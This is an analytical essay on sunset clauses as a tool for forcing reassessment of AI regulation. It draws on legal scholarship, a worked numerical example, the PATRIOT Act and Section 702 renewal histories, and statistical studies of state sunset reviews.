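# Sunset clauses as a way to force reassessment of AI rules

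## What a sunset clause does, and the case for it under uncertainty

A sunset clause ends a law, rule or commitment on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Most laws have no such date and stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Lawmakers have put expiry dates on tax cuts, bankruptcy codes, emergency aid and whole government agencies, and sunset clauses now appear in laws and bills on artificial intelligence. The argument for using them there is an old one about technology in general. McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets* cites a 1994 report from a Republican-leaning think tank on how quickly technology can undo the assumptions behind a regulation, while the officials and interest groups that benefit from the regulation keep defending it. An expiry date brings the rule back before lawmakers even if no one has a motive to reopen it.

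A sunset clause brings a rule back to lawmakers but doesn't determine what they do with it. They may conduct a real review, gathering evidence on how the rule has worked and letting that evidence change their decision. They may renew the rule without review, extending it almost unchanged without considering new evidence. Or they may fail to agree, in which case the rule lapses by deadlock although nobody judged it unnecessary.

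Several related devices are called sunsets. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) distinguishes the standard sunset, where the date alone ends the law, from the conditional sunset, whose effect depends on a stated test, such as an evaluation finding that the law works. An agency sunset is a state law that abolishes public bodies on a schedule unless the legislature votes to keep them. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for the US Congressional Research Service, describes the usual scheme as a threat of abolition combined with guidelines for evaluating what the body has done.

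A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a certain date but, unlike a sunset clause, does not make the rule expire. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) gives an American example. Since 1998 the Federal Communications Commission has had to review its rules for telecommunications providers in every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made them unnecessary. The word "sunset" in a title can be misleading. A 1995 House bill had it in its name but, as McKinley points out, no rule would have needed a vote of Congress to survive. The agency in charge of each rule would have decided whether to keep it.

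### How expiry moves the burden

Formally, temporary and permanent statutes differ only in whether they lapse or stay in force when the legislature does nothing. The difference matters because legislating is hard. A US federal statute has to pass the House and the Senate and then win the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Lawmakers who want to repeal a permanent rule must win at every one of those points, while its defenders need to win at only one. An expiry date reverses this, because the defenders must then pass a renewal and the opponents can end the rule by blocking it in a single chamber.

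When members of the First Congress debated whether a law on import duties should have an expiry date, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block repeal. Underhill and Ayres say that adding a date shifts the burden of persuasion to those who want renewal. Deadlock, which would otherwise keep the rule in force, can then cause it to lapse. Kysar (2011) reports in *Lasting Legislation* that Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar, objected that sunset provisions merely give opponents of regulation the advantage of inertia, and so put good laws at risk along with bad ones.

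Legislators used sunset clauses long before the clauses had that name. Gersen finds that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had a standing committee to report on temporary laws due for renewal. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after nineteen years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. Madison replied that generations have no clear boundaries, and that each approaching expiry would breed instability and faction. The Constitution applies the principle more narrowly by limiting army appropriations to two years, so that, in Alexander Hamilton's words, Congress must deliberate on a standing army "once at least in every two years". The Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, ran only until 3 March 1801. The modern sunset movement began with the Colorado branch of Common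 Cause, a citizens' lobby frustrated by its attempts to reform the state's regulators. Colorado passed the first agency sunset law in 1976, and McMurtry counts 36 states with some version of one by 1982.

### Learning from a rule that can end

Gersen's defence of temporary laws is largely about information. Lawmakers know at least as much about a policy some years after enactment as they did at the start, so they are more likely to reach the right policy by deciding in stages than by deciding once. The advantage depends on how likely the first decision was to be wrong. If lawmakers got it right, an expiry date gains them little, and they must legislate again and give opponents a chance to end a good law.

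For this reason, Gersen wants laws on newly recognised risks to be temporary by default, because that is where ignorance is greatest and where a recent, vivid disaster may have led the public to overestimate the danger. The test case is American law after the attacks of September 2001, including the PATRIOT Act. An expiry date delays the long-term commitment until the alarm has had time to fade, though Gersen does not claim that it corrects anyone's beliefs.

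Another argument for sunset clauses is that they give legislators leverage over lobbyists. Companies often know more than legislators about an issue and have reasons to hide what hurts them. If they must come back in a few years, legislators can punish them for having misled Congress the first time. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors pay out in stages and can walk away at each one. The comparison is slightly generous to legislatures, as Gersen partly concedes, because investors can write milestones into a contract, while lawmakers find it harder to say in advance what success would look like. Lawmakers try to define success in advance when they write a conditional sunset.

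Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws take more political effort in general, but the effort comes at different times. A temporary law is easier to pass and to defend in its early years, since few people will work in year two to repeal a law that expires in year three. Supporters have more to do later, when they must assemble a majority again, which is harder than blocking a repeal. The clause therefore spreads out the work of enactment and leaves part of it to a future legislature. With a ten-year term, the effect is weak at first because everybody treats the law as permanent until the expiry date approaches.

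Gersen also warns that legislators may give temporary measures less thought because they are temporary, in which case the better information does not help.

Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, takes the learning argument further and argues that governments should sometimes try the policy that looks worse. Suppose Policy A is familiar and yields 50 a year. Policy B costs 20 to set up and has a one-in-five chance of yielding 120 a year. Otherwise it yields nothing, so its average yield is 24 a year. At a discount rate of ten per cent, A is worth 500 over an indefinite future. Trying B for a year is worth about 586, because the government can keep B if it succeeds and return to A if it fails.

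The result holds only if the government can see whether B has worked and can then drop it. If it must keep B for four years before changing course, A is again the better choice. Because statutes are hard to drop, Listokin recommends sunset clauses, which reverse a policy by default. One law could schedule several trial policies in sequence, each with its own term. After the last trial, Listokin would allow a "penalty sunset", a fallback so unpleasant that legislators would have to overcome their inertia and choose.

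### Option value, and which step is hard to undo

The advice changes if B is irreversible. In this case, Listokin gives B a 60 per cent chance of success, which makes it better than A on average, and assumes that its true value will become known in a year whether or not anyone adopts it. Adopting B immediately is worth 700, while waiting a year and then deciding is worth about 874. The difference is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

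The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If the benefits of the wilderness are uncertain and time will reveal more about them, preserving it now has an extra value that a calculation ignoring future learning leaves out. This value comes from being able to act on what one learns. It doesn't depend on caution, since Arrow and Fisher derived it for a decision-maker with no aversion to risk. Economists call it quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present.

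To apply this to a sunset clause, one has to ask whether the irreversible step is imposing the rule or going without it. A regulation may require factories to install equipment that is useful only for compliance, and repeal will not return the money. But if a law protecting Arrow and Fisher's wilderness lapses for even a year, developers may have enough time to destroy the wilderness. An expiry date on such a law formally keeps the legislature's options open, but it exposes the land to a loss that no later law could reverse.

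### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs 10 a year. With probability one half it prevents harm worth 24 a year, and otherwise it prevents nothing. Its expected net benefit is 2 a year, so a permanent rule is worth 20 over ten years.

Now suppose the rule expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it. It produces an average gain of 4 in those two years. If lawmakers then hold a perfect review, they renew the rule only if it works, in which case it gains 14 a year for eight more years, or 112. The rule has an even chance of working, so the review adds an average of 56, for a total of 60. If they renew without review, the average total is 20, the same as for the permanent rule. If they deadlock, the rule lapses and the average total is 4.

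| At the end of year two | Value if a lapse does no lasting damage | Value if losing a needed rule also causes an irreversible loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Real review | 60 | 60 |
| Renewal without review | 20 | 20 |
| Lapse by deadlock | 4 | −96 |
| No expiry date (permanent rule) | 20 | 20 |

Compared with the permanent rule, a real review gains 40 and a lapse loses 16. The clause is therefore the better choice if a real review is more than 0.4 times as likely as a lapse (16 divided by 40). Even a clause that produced two lapses for every real review would be better than the permanent rule.

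The irreversible loss makes it much harder. Lawmakers who deadlock lose a needed rule half the time, which lowers the average value of a lapse by 100, to minus 96. That is 116 below the permanent rule, and the ratio rises to 2.9. A clause with a 30 per cent chance of a real review, a 10 per cent chance of a lapse and a 60 per cent chance of routine renewal is worth 30.4 if lapses do no lasting damage. With the irreversible loss it is worth 20.4, barely more than the permanent rule's 20.

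The example is crude. It ignores discounting, assumes that two years of evidence is conclusive and that the review is free, and allows lawmakers only to keep or drop the rule, when they would often want to amend it. Its biggest omission is that a legislature can also repeal a permanent rule. If lawmakers might have reviewed the permanent rule at year two anyway, those reviews don't count as a benefit of the clause. For the clause to be better than a permanent rule, the chance of a real review with it must then exceed the chance of one without it by 0.4 times the chance of a lapse in the mild case, and by 2.9 times in the irreversible case. If the chance of a review without the clause is one in ten, the clause just described needs a 14 per cent chance of review in the mild case and 39 per cent in the irreversible case, and it meets only the first requirement.

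Another correction favours the sunset clause. Underhill and Ayres describe the common belief that sunset dates help bills pass, because opponents know they will get a second chance to contest the law. If a rule could not have passed without its date, it should be compared with having no rule at all. Having no rule is worth 0 in the mild case and minus 100 in the irreversible one, and even a rule that lapses does slightly better.

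### Objections

The arithmetic also assumes that the expiry date has no effect until it arrives. Kysar, who recommends a presumption against temporary laws, thinks it disrupts the plans of citizens and officials from the start and distorts the evidence. Taxpayers rush to complete transactions before a temporary tax cut expires. A firm may delay complying with an expensive environmental rule that looks likely to lapse. Reviewers who want to know how a lasting rule would work will then have data on how people behave under a temporary one.

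Kysar's other main objection concerns rents, meaning the campaign contributions, votes and other benefits that interest groups give legislators in return for favourable laws. Gersen points out that a law giving a group a benefit *v* every year for ever is worth *v*/(1 − δ) to it today, where δ is the weight it puts on a benefit one year off. A law with an end date is worth less, so the group should pay less for it. But legislators can sell a temporary law again at every expiry, and Kysar argues that they do, and that lobbyists profit too. On this account, the repeated meetings that Gersen relies on to keep lobbyists honest are just as likely to lead to capture, where the legislator serves the group whatever the evidence.

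Kysar adds that a law without an expiry date need not be permanent. Her example is a ban on HIV-positive foreign visitors, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and lifted in 2008, in line with a new scientific consensus. The fifteen-year delay somewhat weakens her example.

Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's case is compelling for tax but that she applies it too broadly. Tax is unusual because Congress puts expiry dates on tax cuts largely to make them look cheaper under budget rules, a motive absent from most safety regulation. Kysar also relaxes her presumption for emergencies and experiments. She is sceptical of Gersen's psychological account of overreaction, but the two differ little on genuine trials of untested rules.

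The harder dispute is over who will influence the renewal decision. Two law professors, Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia, disagree about this in financial regulation. Romano argues that Congress passes financial laws during crises, hurriedly and with poor information, and seldom corrects them later, so such laws ought to expire unless a review supports them. Coffee answers that a dispersed public pays attention to banks only during a crisis, and that by the expiry date only the industry is still paying attention. Kysar makes the same point about legislation generally: when a measure affects a few groups acutely and the wider public only slightly, those groups will spend resources on winning over lawmakers while the public remains inattentive.

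McKinley attributes the demand for sunset laws to the same imbalance, since a narrow constituency that lives off a regulation will defend it long after everyone else has forgotten why it exists. The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends heavily on which side the organised interest is on. If it profits from the rule, it will press for renewal, and the rule is likely to be renewed without review. If the rule burdens it, as a safety law would burden a handful of large firms, it only has to block renewal in one chamber until the date has passed. That makes a lapse more likely relative to a real review, and the harm from letting a safety law lapse may be irreversible.

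## What happened when US laws reached their expiry dates

In October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. It set sixteen provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Some of those powers have come up for renewal many times since, so the Act is a good case for examining whether lawmakers gather new evidence or change the text when a law is due to expire, and whether any lapse was deliberate.

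### The PATRIOT Act from 2001 to 2011

Three powers stayed temporary throughout. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. Section 215 let the government demand any "tangible thing" for a foreign intelligence investigation, whereas earlier law had covered only four kinds of business record. The "lone wolf" provision, which Congress added in 2004, let agents target a foreigner suspected of terrorism without linking that person to a group or a state. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces all three until they expired.

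| Expiry date | What Congress did | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended the powers for a few weeks at a time | None |
| Early 2006 | Made most of the sixteen provisions permanent and renewed these three powers to the end of 2009 | New limits and a right of challenge |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended them to 28 February 2010 | None |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended them to 28 February 2011 | None |
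| 28 February 2011 | Extended them to 27 May 2011 | None |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended them to 1 June 2015 | None |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then revived them a day later until 15 December 2019 | An end to bulk collection |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended them to 15 March 2020 | None |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse | A return to the wording of October 2001 |

The 2006 renewal of the Patriot Act came closest to the reassessment that supporters of sunset clauses want. Committees held many hearings in 2005, and the resulting law was tighter than the one it replaced. Under the original Section 215, the government only had to state that it wanted records for an investigation. From 2006 it had to present facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. A company or library that received an order could now challenge it before a judge, and a request for library, medical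 or tax records needed approval from one of three senior FBI officials. Agents using a roving wiretap had to notify the court within ten days of starting to listen at a new place.

The same law also made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent, so the sunset clause led to only one review of most of the temporary powers, four years after the attacks.

The next four deadlines produced much less. In a September 2009 letter that Liu cites, the Justice Department told the Senate that it had never relied on the lone wolf provision in an investigation. A review ought to weigh such evidence, although an unused power can still be worth holding in reserve. Congress extended the provision unchanged four times between December 2009 and May 2011, the first time in a section of a defence spending act.

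In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), the constitutional law scholar John Finn found that sunset provisions in antiterrorism laws improved deliberation, but only modestly. The PATRIOT Act's record up to then fits his finding. Congress added some procedural safeguards at the first deadline, but at later ones it mostly just extended the expiring provisions.

### What the Snowden disclosures added

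The later renewals involved little scrutiny partly because the most important fact about Section 215 was secret. An expiry date can bring a law back to Congress for a vote, but it doesn't make classified information public. Beginning in 2006, the government used court orders under Section 215 to collect domestic phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of this only in the summer of 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). By then, the section had come up for renewal four more times.

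The leaks prompted the inquiry that the expiry dates had failed to prompt. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection.

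Yet disclosure alone did not change the statute. In November 2014, when the deadline was still six months away, a reform bill fell two votes short of the sixty it needed to proceed in the Senate. The powers expired on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived them with new limits. When requesting records, the government now had to name a person, account, device or something similarly specific, and could no longer ask for everything from a postal district or phone company. In terrorism cases, the Act allowed somewhat wider searches, covering the call records of a suspect and of the people the suspect had been in contact with.

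Before Section 215 expired, senators who wanted to extend it unchanged could block reform and hope to get their way. Once it had expired, it would stay lapsed if Congress did nothing. Neither the leaks nor the expiry date had been enough alone, which suggests that reform needed both. But the court ruling might have forced Congress to act within a year or so even if Section 215 had been permanent.

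### Expiry in 2020, and the grandfather clauses

By the next deadline, lawmakers had a good deal of evidence about the system they had designed in 2015. In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might give up the call records programme. Congress extended the powers once more, briefly, and on 11 March 2020 the House passed a bill that would have ended the programme and barred the use of Section 215 to obtain location data. The powers expired four days later. The Senate passed an amended version of the bill in May, and on 1 June the House asked for a conference to settle the differences, but the bill went no further.

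Both chambers reviewed the evidence and voted to keep the powers in a narrower form, but deadlock caused the powers to lapse. The law reverted to its form on 25 October 2001, which covered four kinds of business record and which neither chamber had voted for.

The powers remained available in some cases after they expired, because Congress had attached a grandfather clause to each of them. These clauses let the government keep using the powers in any investigation that started before the expiry date, and for any offence committed before it. For example, the government can still seek a lone wolf order against a foreigner who took part in international terrorism in 2019. Liu notes that none of the extensions changed these clauses. An investigation into a long-lived organisation could presumably go on using the old powers for years.

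Grandfathering makes a lapse less dangerous, because losing a needed rule is then less likely to do irreversible harm. It also takes away some of the pressure to decide. If the agencies can carry on with their existing cases, legislators lose little by leaving a negotiation unfinished, as they have with this one.

### Section 702

A larger surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expired in 2026. It dates from 2008 and lets the NSA and other agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The government attributes more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information collected this way (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The agencies also collect messages to and from Americans, which the FBI has been able to search without a warrant. FBI analysts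 have made improper searches, including some related to the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021 (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026).

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House rejected a five-year renewal and the eighteen-month one that President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law to 30 April. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with substantial changes. Officials would have needed a lawyer's approval before a targeted search for an American's information and a written justification for each query, and deliberate misuse could have brought five years in prison, WYSU (2026) reported. But House leaders had won over conservative holdouts by attaching a ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension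 with no changes, and the House passed it by 261 to 111, moving the expiry date to 12 June.

New evidence emerged that spring, but most of the public could not see it. On 17 March the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme in secret, approved it for another year. CyberScoop reported that the court's opinion also barred the agencies from using certain tools to analyse communications, and that the Justice Department was appealing. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, said the court had found major compliance problems. As part of the deal over the April extension, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the ruling within fifteen days. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) found no sign that it had been published by 22 June, ten days after the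 law expired.

Meanwhile, Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no known background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his existing post to promote mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's opponents, and Democrats who had always supported Section 702 now refused to extend it while he was in line for the job. On 5 June the Senate rejected a motion to proceed with an extension by 47 votes to 52. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) lists seven Republicans among the opponents and reports that a key objection among them was the lack of a warrant requirement. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 to 218, with nineteen Republicans against it. Members then left for a recess, and the law expired on 12 June.

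States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) described the law's expiry as the first missed deadline in nearly two decades. Demand Progress, which campaigns against the surveillance programme, points to an earlier lapse in April 2024, though it lasted only hours.

The programme lapsed mostly because of deadlock. The House had voted for a reformed version six weeks earlier, and many of the Democrats who blocked the June extension wanted the programme to continue under someone other than Pulte. A minority did object to the law itself, and the quarrel over Pulte made their votes matter more. By the middle of June, Trump also opposed renewal unless Congress attached a voting bill, the SAVE America Act. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse on that demand in its headline, but news reports on the two failed votes attributed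 them to Pulte and the warrant question.

The deadline may even have hindered a review. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told States Newsroom that holding the vote at the last minute, amid warnings of terrorist attacks, can be a way to prevent votes on amendments such as a warrant requirement. On this account, a sunset clause gives the leadership a reason to say there is no time to discuss the text.

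### Why the surveillance continued

The agencies kept collecting after 12 June because Congress had planned for a lapse. Under the 2008 law, any order or directive already in effect stays in effect until its own expiry date, and the court's March approval runs for a year. Companies must therefore keep handing over data until 17 March 2027.

Some lawmakers doubted this would hold. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had tested the theory, and Rick Crawford, its Republican chairman, thought companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Both worries look overstated. The Congressional Research Service explains that the transition provisions expressly preserve that protection, and that the court can still hold an uncooperative company in contempt. When the predecessor of Section 702 lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with a directive and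 the court ordered it to do so, according to the Brennan Center. That precedent concerned an earlier statute with similar wording.

When the March approval runs out, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The effective deadline is therefore nine months later than the statutory one, and Congress has acted accordingly. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry. In late July the Senate confirmed a new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which removed the original obstacle, but Congress did not renew the law.

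The law was still expired on 20 November, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described a push to renew it before the end of the year. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Himes favoured acting quickly because "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes in the new year, he said in an interview quoted in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Wyden wanted major reforms first and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them.

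Both men expected the text to depend on which Congress voted on it. Gersen argued for temporary laws because a later legislature knows more. But a later legislature may also have a different majority, so whoever can bring the vote forward or delay it can partly choose which legislature reviews the law.

### Guns, internet taxes and cyber threats

Outside surveillance, the federal ban on assault weapons shows how little a required study can settle. Congress passed the ban in 1994 for ten years and ordered the attorney general to report on its effects within thirty months. Researchers studied it, and in a 2004 update Christopher Koper and colleagues judged that its effect on gun violence was likely to be small at best, perhaps too small to measure. Part of the reason was another grandfather clause, which let people keep and resell the weapons and large magazines they already owned. The supply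 therefore shrank slowly, and ten years was too short to see the ban's full effect. Supporters could still argue that the ban needed more time, while opponents could argue that it had failed.

In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's sponsors then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it, extension included, by 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban ended on 13 September 2004.

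The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a temporary measure and eventually became permanent. It barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online commerce. This temporary federal preemption of state law is a precedent for recent proposals on state AI laws. Congress also set up a commission to study the question, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations. Congress extended the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007, adjusting the definition of internet access along the way, and then for months at a time in 2014 and 2015. It let the moratorium lapse twice, once for more than a year, and renewed it each time. The permanent ban came in February 2016 as part of a trade law. Internet companies and their customers had come to rely on the exemption, and states that wanted the revenue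 never had enough votes to end it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on its expiry date, 30 September 2025, despite support from industry and both parties. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with one another and with the government. An extension was part of a government spending bill, but the bill failed and the government shut down. Congress revived the Act on 12 November in the bill that ended the shutdown, unchanged and only until 30 January 2026, and later extended it again for a short time. Its grandfather clause was narrower than the one in Section 702 because it covered only information shared before the expiry date, so a company that wanted to pass on a warning in October had no assurance of protection.

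### The limits of case histories

These laws are well known because people fought over them, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. Congress renews many minor programmes without press coverage. Surveillance laws are also unusual because most of the evidence about them is secret, and the agencies that hold it want the laws renewed. A safety rule with publicly observable effects might get a better review, or it might attract so little attention that it gets none.

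We also cannot observe how the same law would have fared without its deadline. The fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions that became permanent in 2006 are a poor comparison group, because Congress chose them for being less controversial and so would be expected to leave them alone anyway. A closer match for the lone wolf provision is another power in the same statute, which lets the government target foreigners involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, also without a link to any foreign power. Liu notes that this power has no expiry date. It remains in force, while the lone wolf provision has lapsed for new cases, and the difference did not result from any finding about which of them the country needs.

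## What statistical studies and an experiment found

American states have carried out far more sunset reviews than Congress has, mostly of little-noticed bodies such as boards that license massage therapists or oversee cemeteries. These reviews are a better guide to ordinary practice than the fights over surveillance and guns. Researchers have counted the bodies that states abolished and looked for effects on spending, regulation and growth. Others have studied whether an expiry date helps a bill pass.

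### What the state reviews produced

By 1990, when Richard Kearney published a survey of the states, 12 of the 36 states with agency sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. The reasons he gave, which Underhill and Ayres quote, include the money and time that reviews took, heavy lobbying by vested interests, low citizen participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed.

The reviews did close some government bodies. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994), reports that states abolished 271 in the first six years and a total of 325 by January 1989. The first figure comes from Common Cause and the second from Kearney, so they may not be strictly comparable. Together, they suggest that states abolished about five times as many bodies in the first six years as in the next seven. Closures didn't always shrink the government. Florida abolished 90 agencies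 under its sunset law and created 104.

Except for Illinois, the states that gave up sunset reviews had weak legislatures, with part-time members and few professional staff. But an earlier study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had linked the same weakness to adopting sunset laws. The legislatures that most wanted help supervising agencies were often the least able to carry out the reviews. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than they brought in.

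Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 more recent reviews from eleven states. Legislators let 104 of the boards or laws (21 per cent) expire. More than half of the reviews came from Ohio, which examines many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share that expired falls to 11 per cent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed nothing in 48 reviews.

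Reviews can be thorough even when few lead to closure. Reviewers typically interview board members, staff and the profession, and read audits and complaint records. Completing a review and acting on it can take several thousand hours. In what they call a nonscientific sample of fifteen outcomes, Baugus and Bose also found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five without, two abolitions and one deferral. Even an unchanged renewal could follow a thorough review that found nothing wrong.

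Texas offers the clearest evidence of real reviews. Each agency evaluates itself, the staff of a Sunset Advisory Commission analyse its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings before recommending whether to keep, reform or abolish it. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed thirteen bodies in 2024 and 2025, and that the legislature enacted three-quarters of the commission's proposed changes to statutes and funding. But *Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and constituency support can easily resist change.

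Baugus and Bose expected that legislators used sunset reviews mainly to extract favours from regulated professions, as Kysar's argument about rents implies, but they found only weak signs of this. Of 25 states with usable information, five gave the decision to a committee more partisan than the legislature, four involved legislative leaders, and one did both.

They concluded that legislatures use the reviews to bargain with governors. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor then runs it, and its policies drift towards what the governor wants. Legislators can threaten to cut its funding, but the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and few people would believe a threat to defund the whole department. An expiry date lets legislators threaten one agency at a time. Texas legislators once let the state's dental board lapse when it failed to reach the compromise they wanted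 with another board.

The explanation is plausible, but Baugus and Bose did not test it directly. They base it on a bargaining model, remarks by legislators and the weakness of other explanations. If they are right, an agency's survival may depend on whether it has given legislators what they asked for, even when reviewers gather plenty of evidence about the agency.

### Spending, regulation and growth

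A 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, summarised by Baugus and Bose, found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Official estimates are much more favourable. A study for Nevada's legislature put Texas's savings up to 2009 at $27 for every dollar spent on reviews, while the Knee Regulatory Research Center gives $17. Such figures depend heavily on forecasts of what a change in the law will save, and nobody can observe what Texas would have spent without its reviews.

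*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, by the economists Russell Sobel and John Dove, compares review procedures in all fifty states and identifies sunset provisions as the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. Requirements to estimate a rule's effect on the state budget, or to present cheaper alternatives, also seemed to help somewhat. In a 2012 version of the study, which the John Locke Foundation describes, Sobel and Dove sorted reviews by who conducts them, what they examine and whether they recur. They found little evidence that it mattered who conducted them.

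This is good evidence that expiry dates are associated with fewer rules, though legislatures that dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt both. It is weak evidence that expiry dates lead legislatures to review rules carefully, because the level of regulation would also fall if a legislature ran out of time and let useful rules lapse.

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make the boldest claim. In a 2026 brief for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt associates adopting a sunset law with real GDP per head about 27 per cent higher within ten years, or roughly $9,000. The pair's 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* applies two methods to state data from 1963 to 2022. Staggered difference-in-differences compares the change in output after each state adopts a sunset law, whatever the year, with the change over the same period in states without one. A synthetic control combines several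 non-adopting states so that their output tracks the adopter's before the law, then uses them to estimate what the adopter would have produced without it.

That would be an enormous effect for a law about reviewing state agencies. It amounts to an extra 2.4 per cent of growth a year for a decade, when American output per head usually grows by about 2 per cent a year. The gains taper after about five years. If nearly all of them come in those first five years, the extra growth is close to 5 per cent a year over that period.

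Quandt's own checks weaken the result. The average effect becomes meaningfully smaller when he drops states that lack a good match, and some groups of adopters show small or even negative effects. The summary that accompanies the study's data, Quandt and Jones's *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026), gives a different headline figure of 59.8 per cent, or $14,000. The two pairs of numbers imply different starting incomes, about $33,000 and $23,000, so they can't describe the same comparison. Because the estimate doubles from one version to another, it is a poor basis for policy.

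The timing is a further problem. Difference-in-differences assumes that, after adjusting for measured differences, adopters and non-adopters would have grown in parallel without the law. By Daniels's dates, 23 states adopted sunset laws in 1976 and 1977, including oil-producing Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alaska, where the oil pipeline opened in 1977. States still without a sunset law in 1982 included Michigan, Ohio and New York, which were losing factory jobs. Oil prices soared in 1979, slipped after 1981 and collapsed in 1986. An oil boom could therefore produce a gain in adopting states that fades after about five years, much like the one Jones and Quandt attribute to sunset laws. Their adjustments may remove some of this, but it is difficult to isolate the effect of a review procedure in the late 1970s.

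The evidence on rules is thinner than the evidence on agencies, but it matters more for AI regulation. Only four states have adopted sunsets for rules. Tennessee did so in 1991, and its agencies' rules now expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Tennessee's output per head was about $3,000 higher than that of its synthetic control, the only robust result from that method. Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that the estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and that Idaho's change was too recent to judge. Many other things affected Tennessee's economy after 1991, and GDP doesn't measure whether legislators examined the rules before renewing them.

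Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws in publications such as *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). That is a reason for outsiders to rerun the analysis, and the data and code are public. Quandt interprets the gains as a one-time effect of early reviews removing the least useful agencies, leaving less for later reviews to remove. The early burst of closures fits this account, but it is much harder to believe that closing a few hundred boards across the country raised output by a quarter.

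### Whether an expiry date helps a bill pass

The case for a sunset clause is stronger if the law could not have passed without one. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, examined a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31 per cent had some time limit, and 13 per cent of those became law, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent bills.

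The raw gap can't show what the clause itself did. A sponsor may add an expiry date because a bill is in trouble, which would make the clause look less helpful than it is. Congress also routinely renews existing programmes for a few years at a time, and those bills would often pass anyway, which would make the clause look more helpful than it is.

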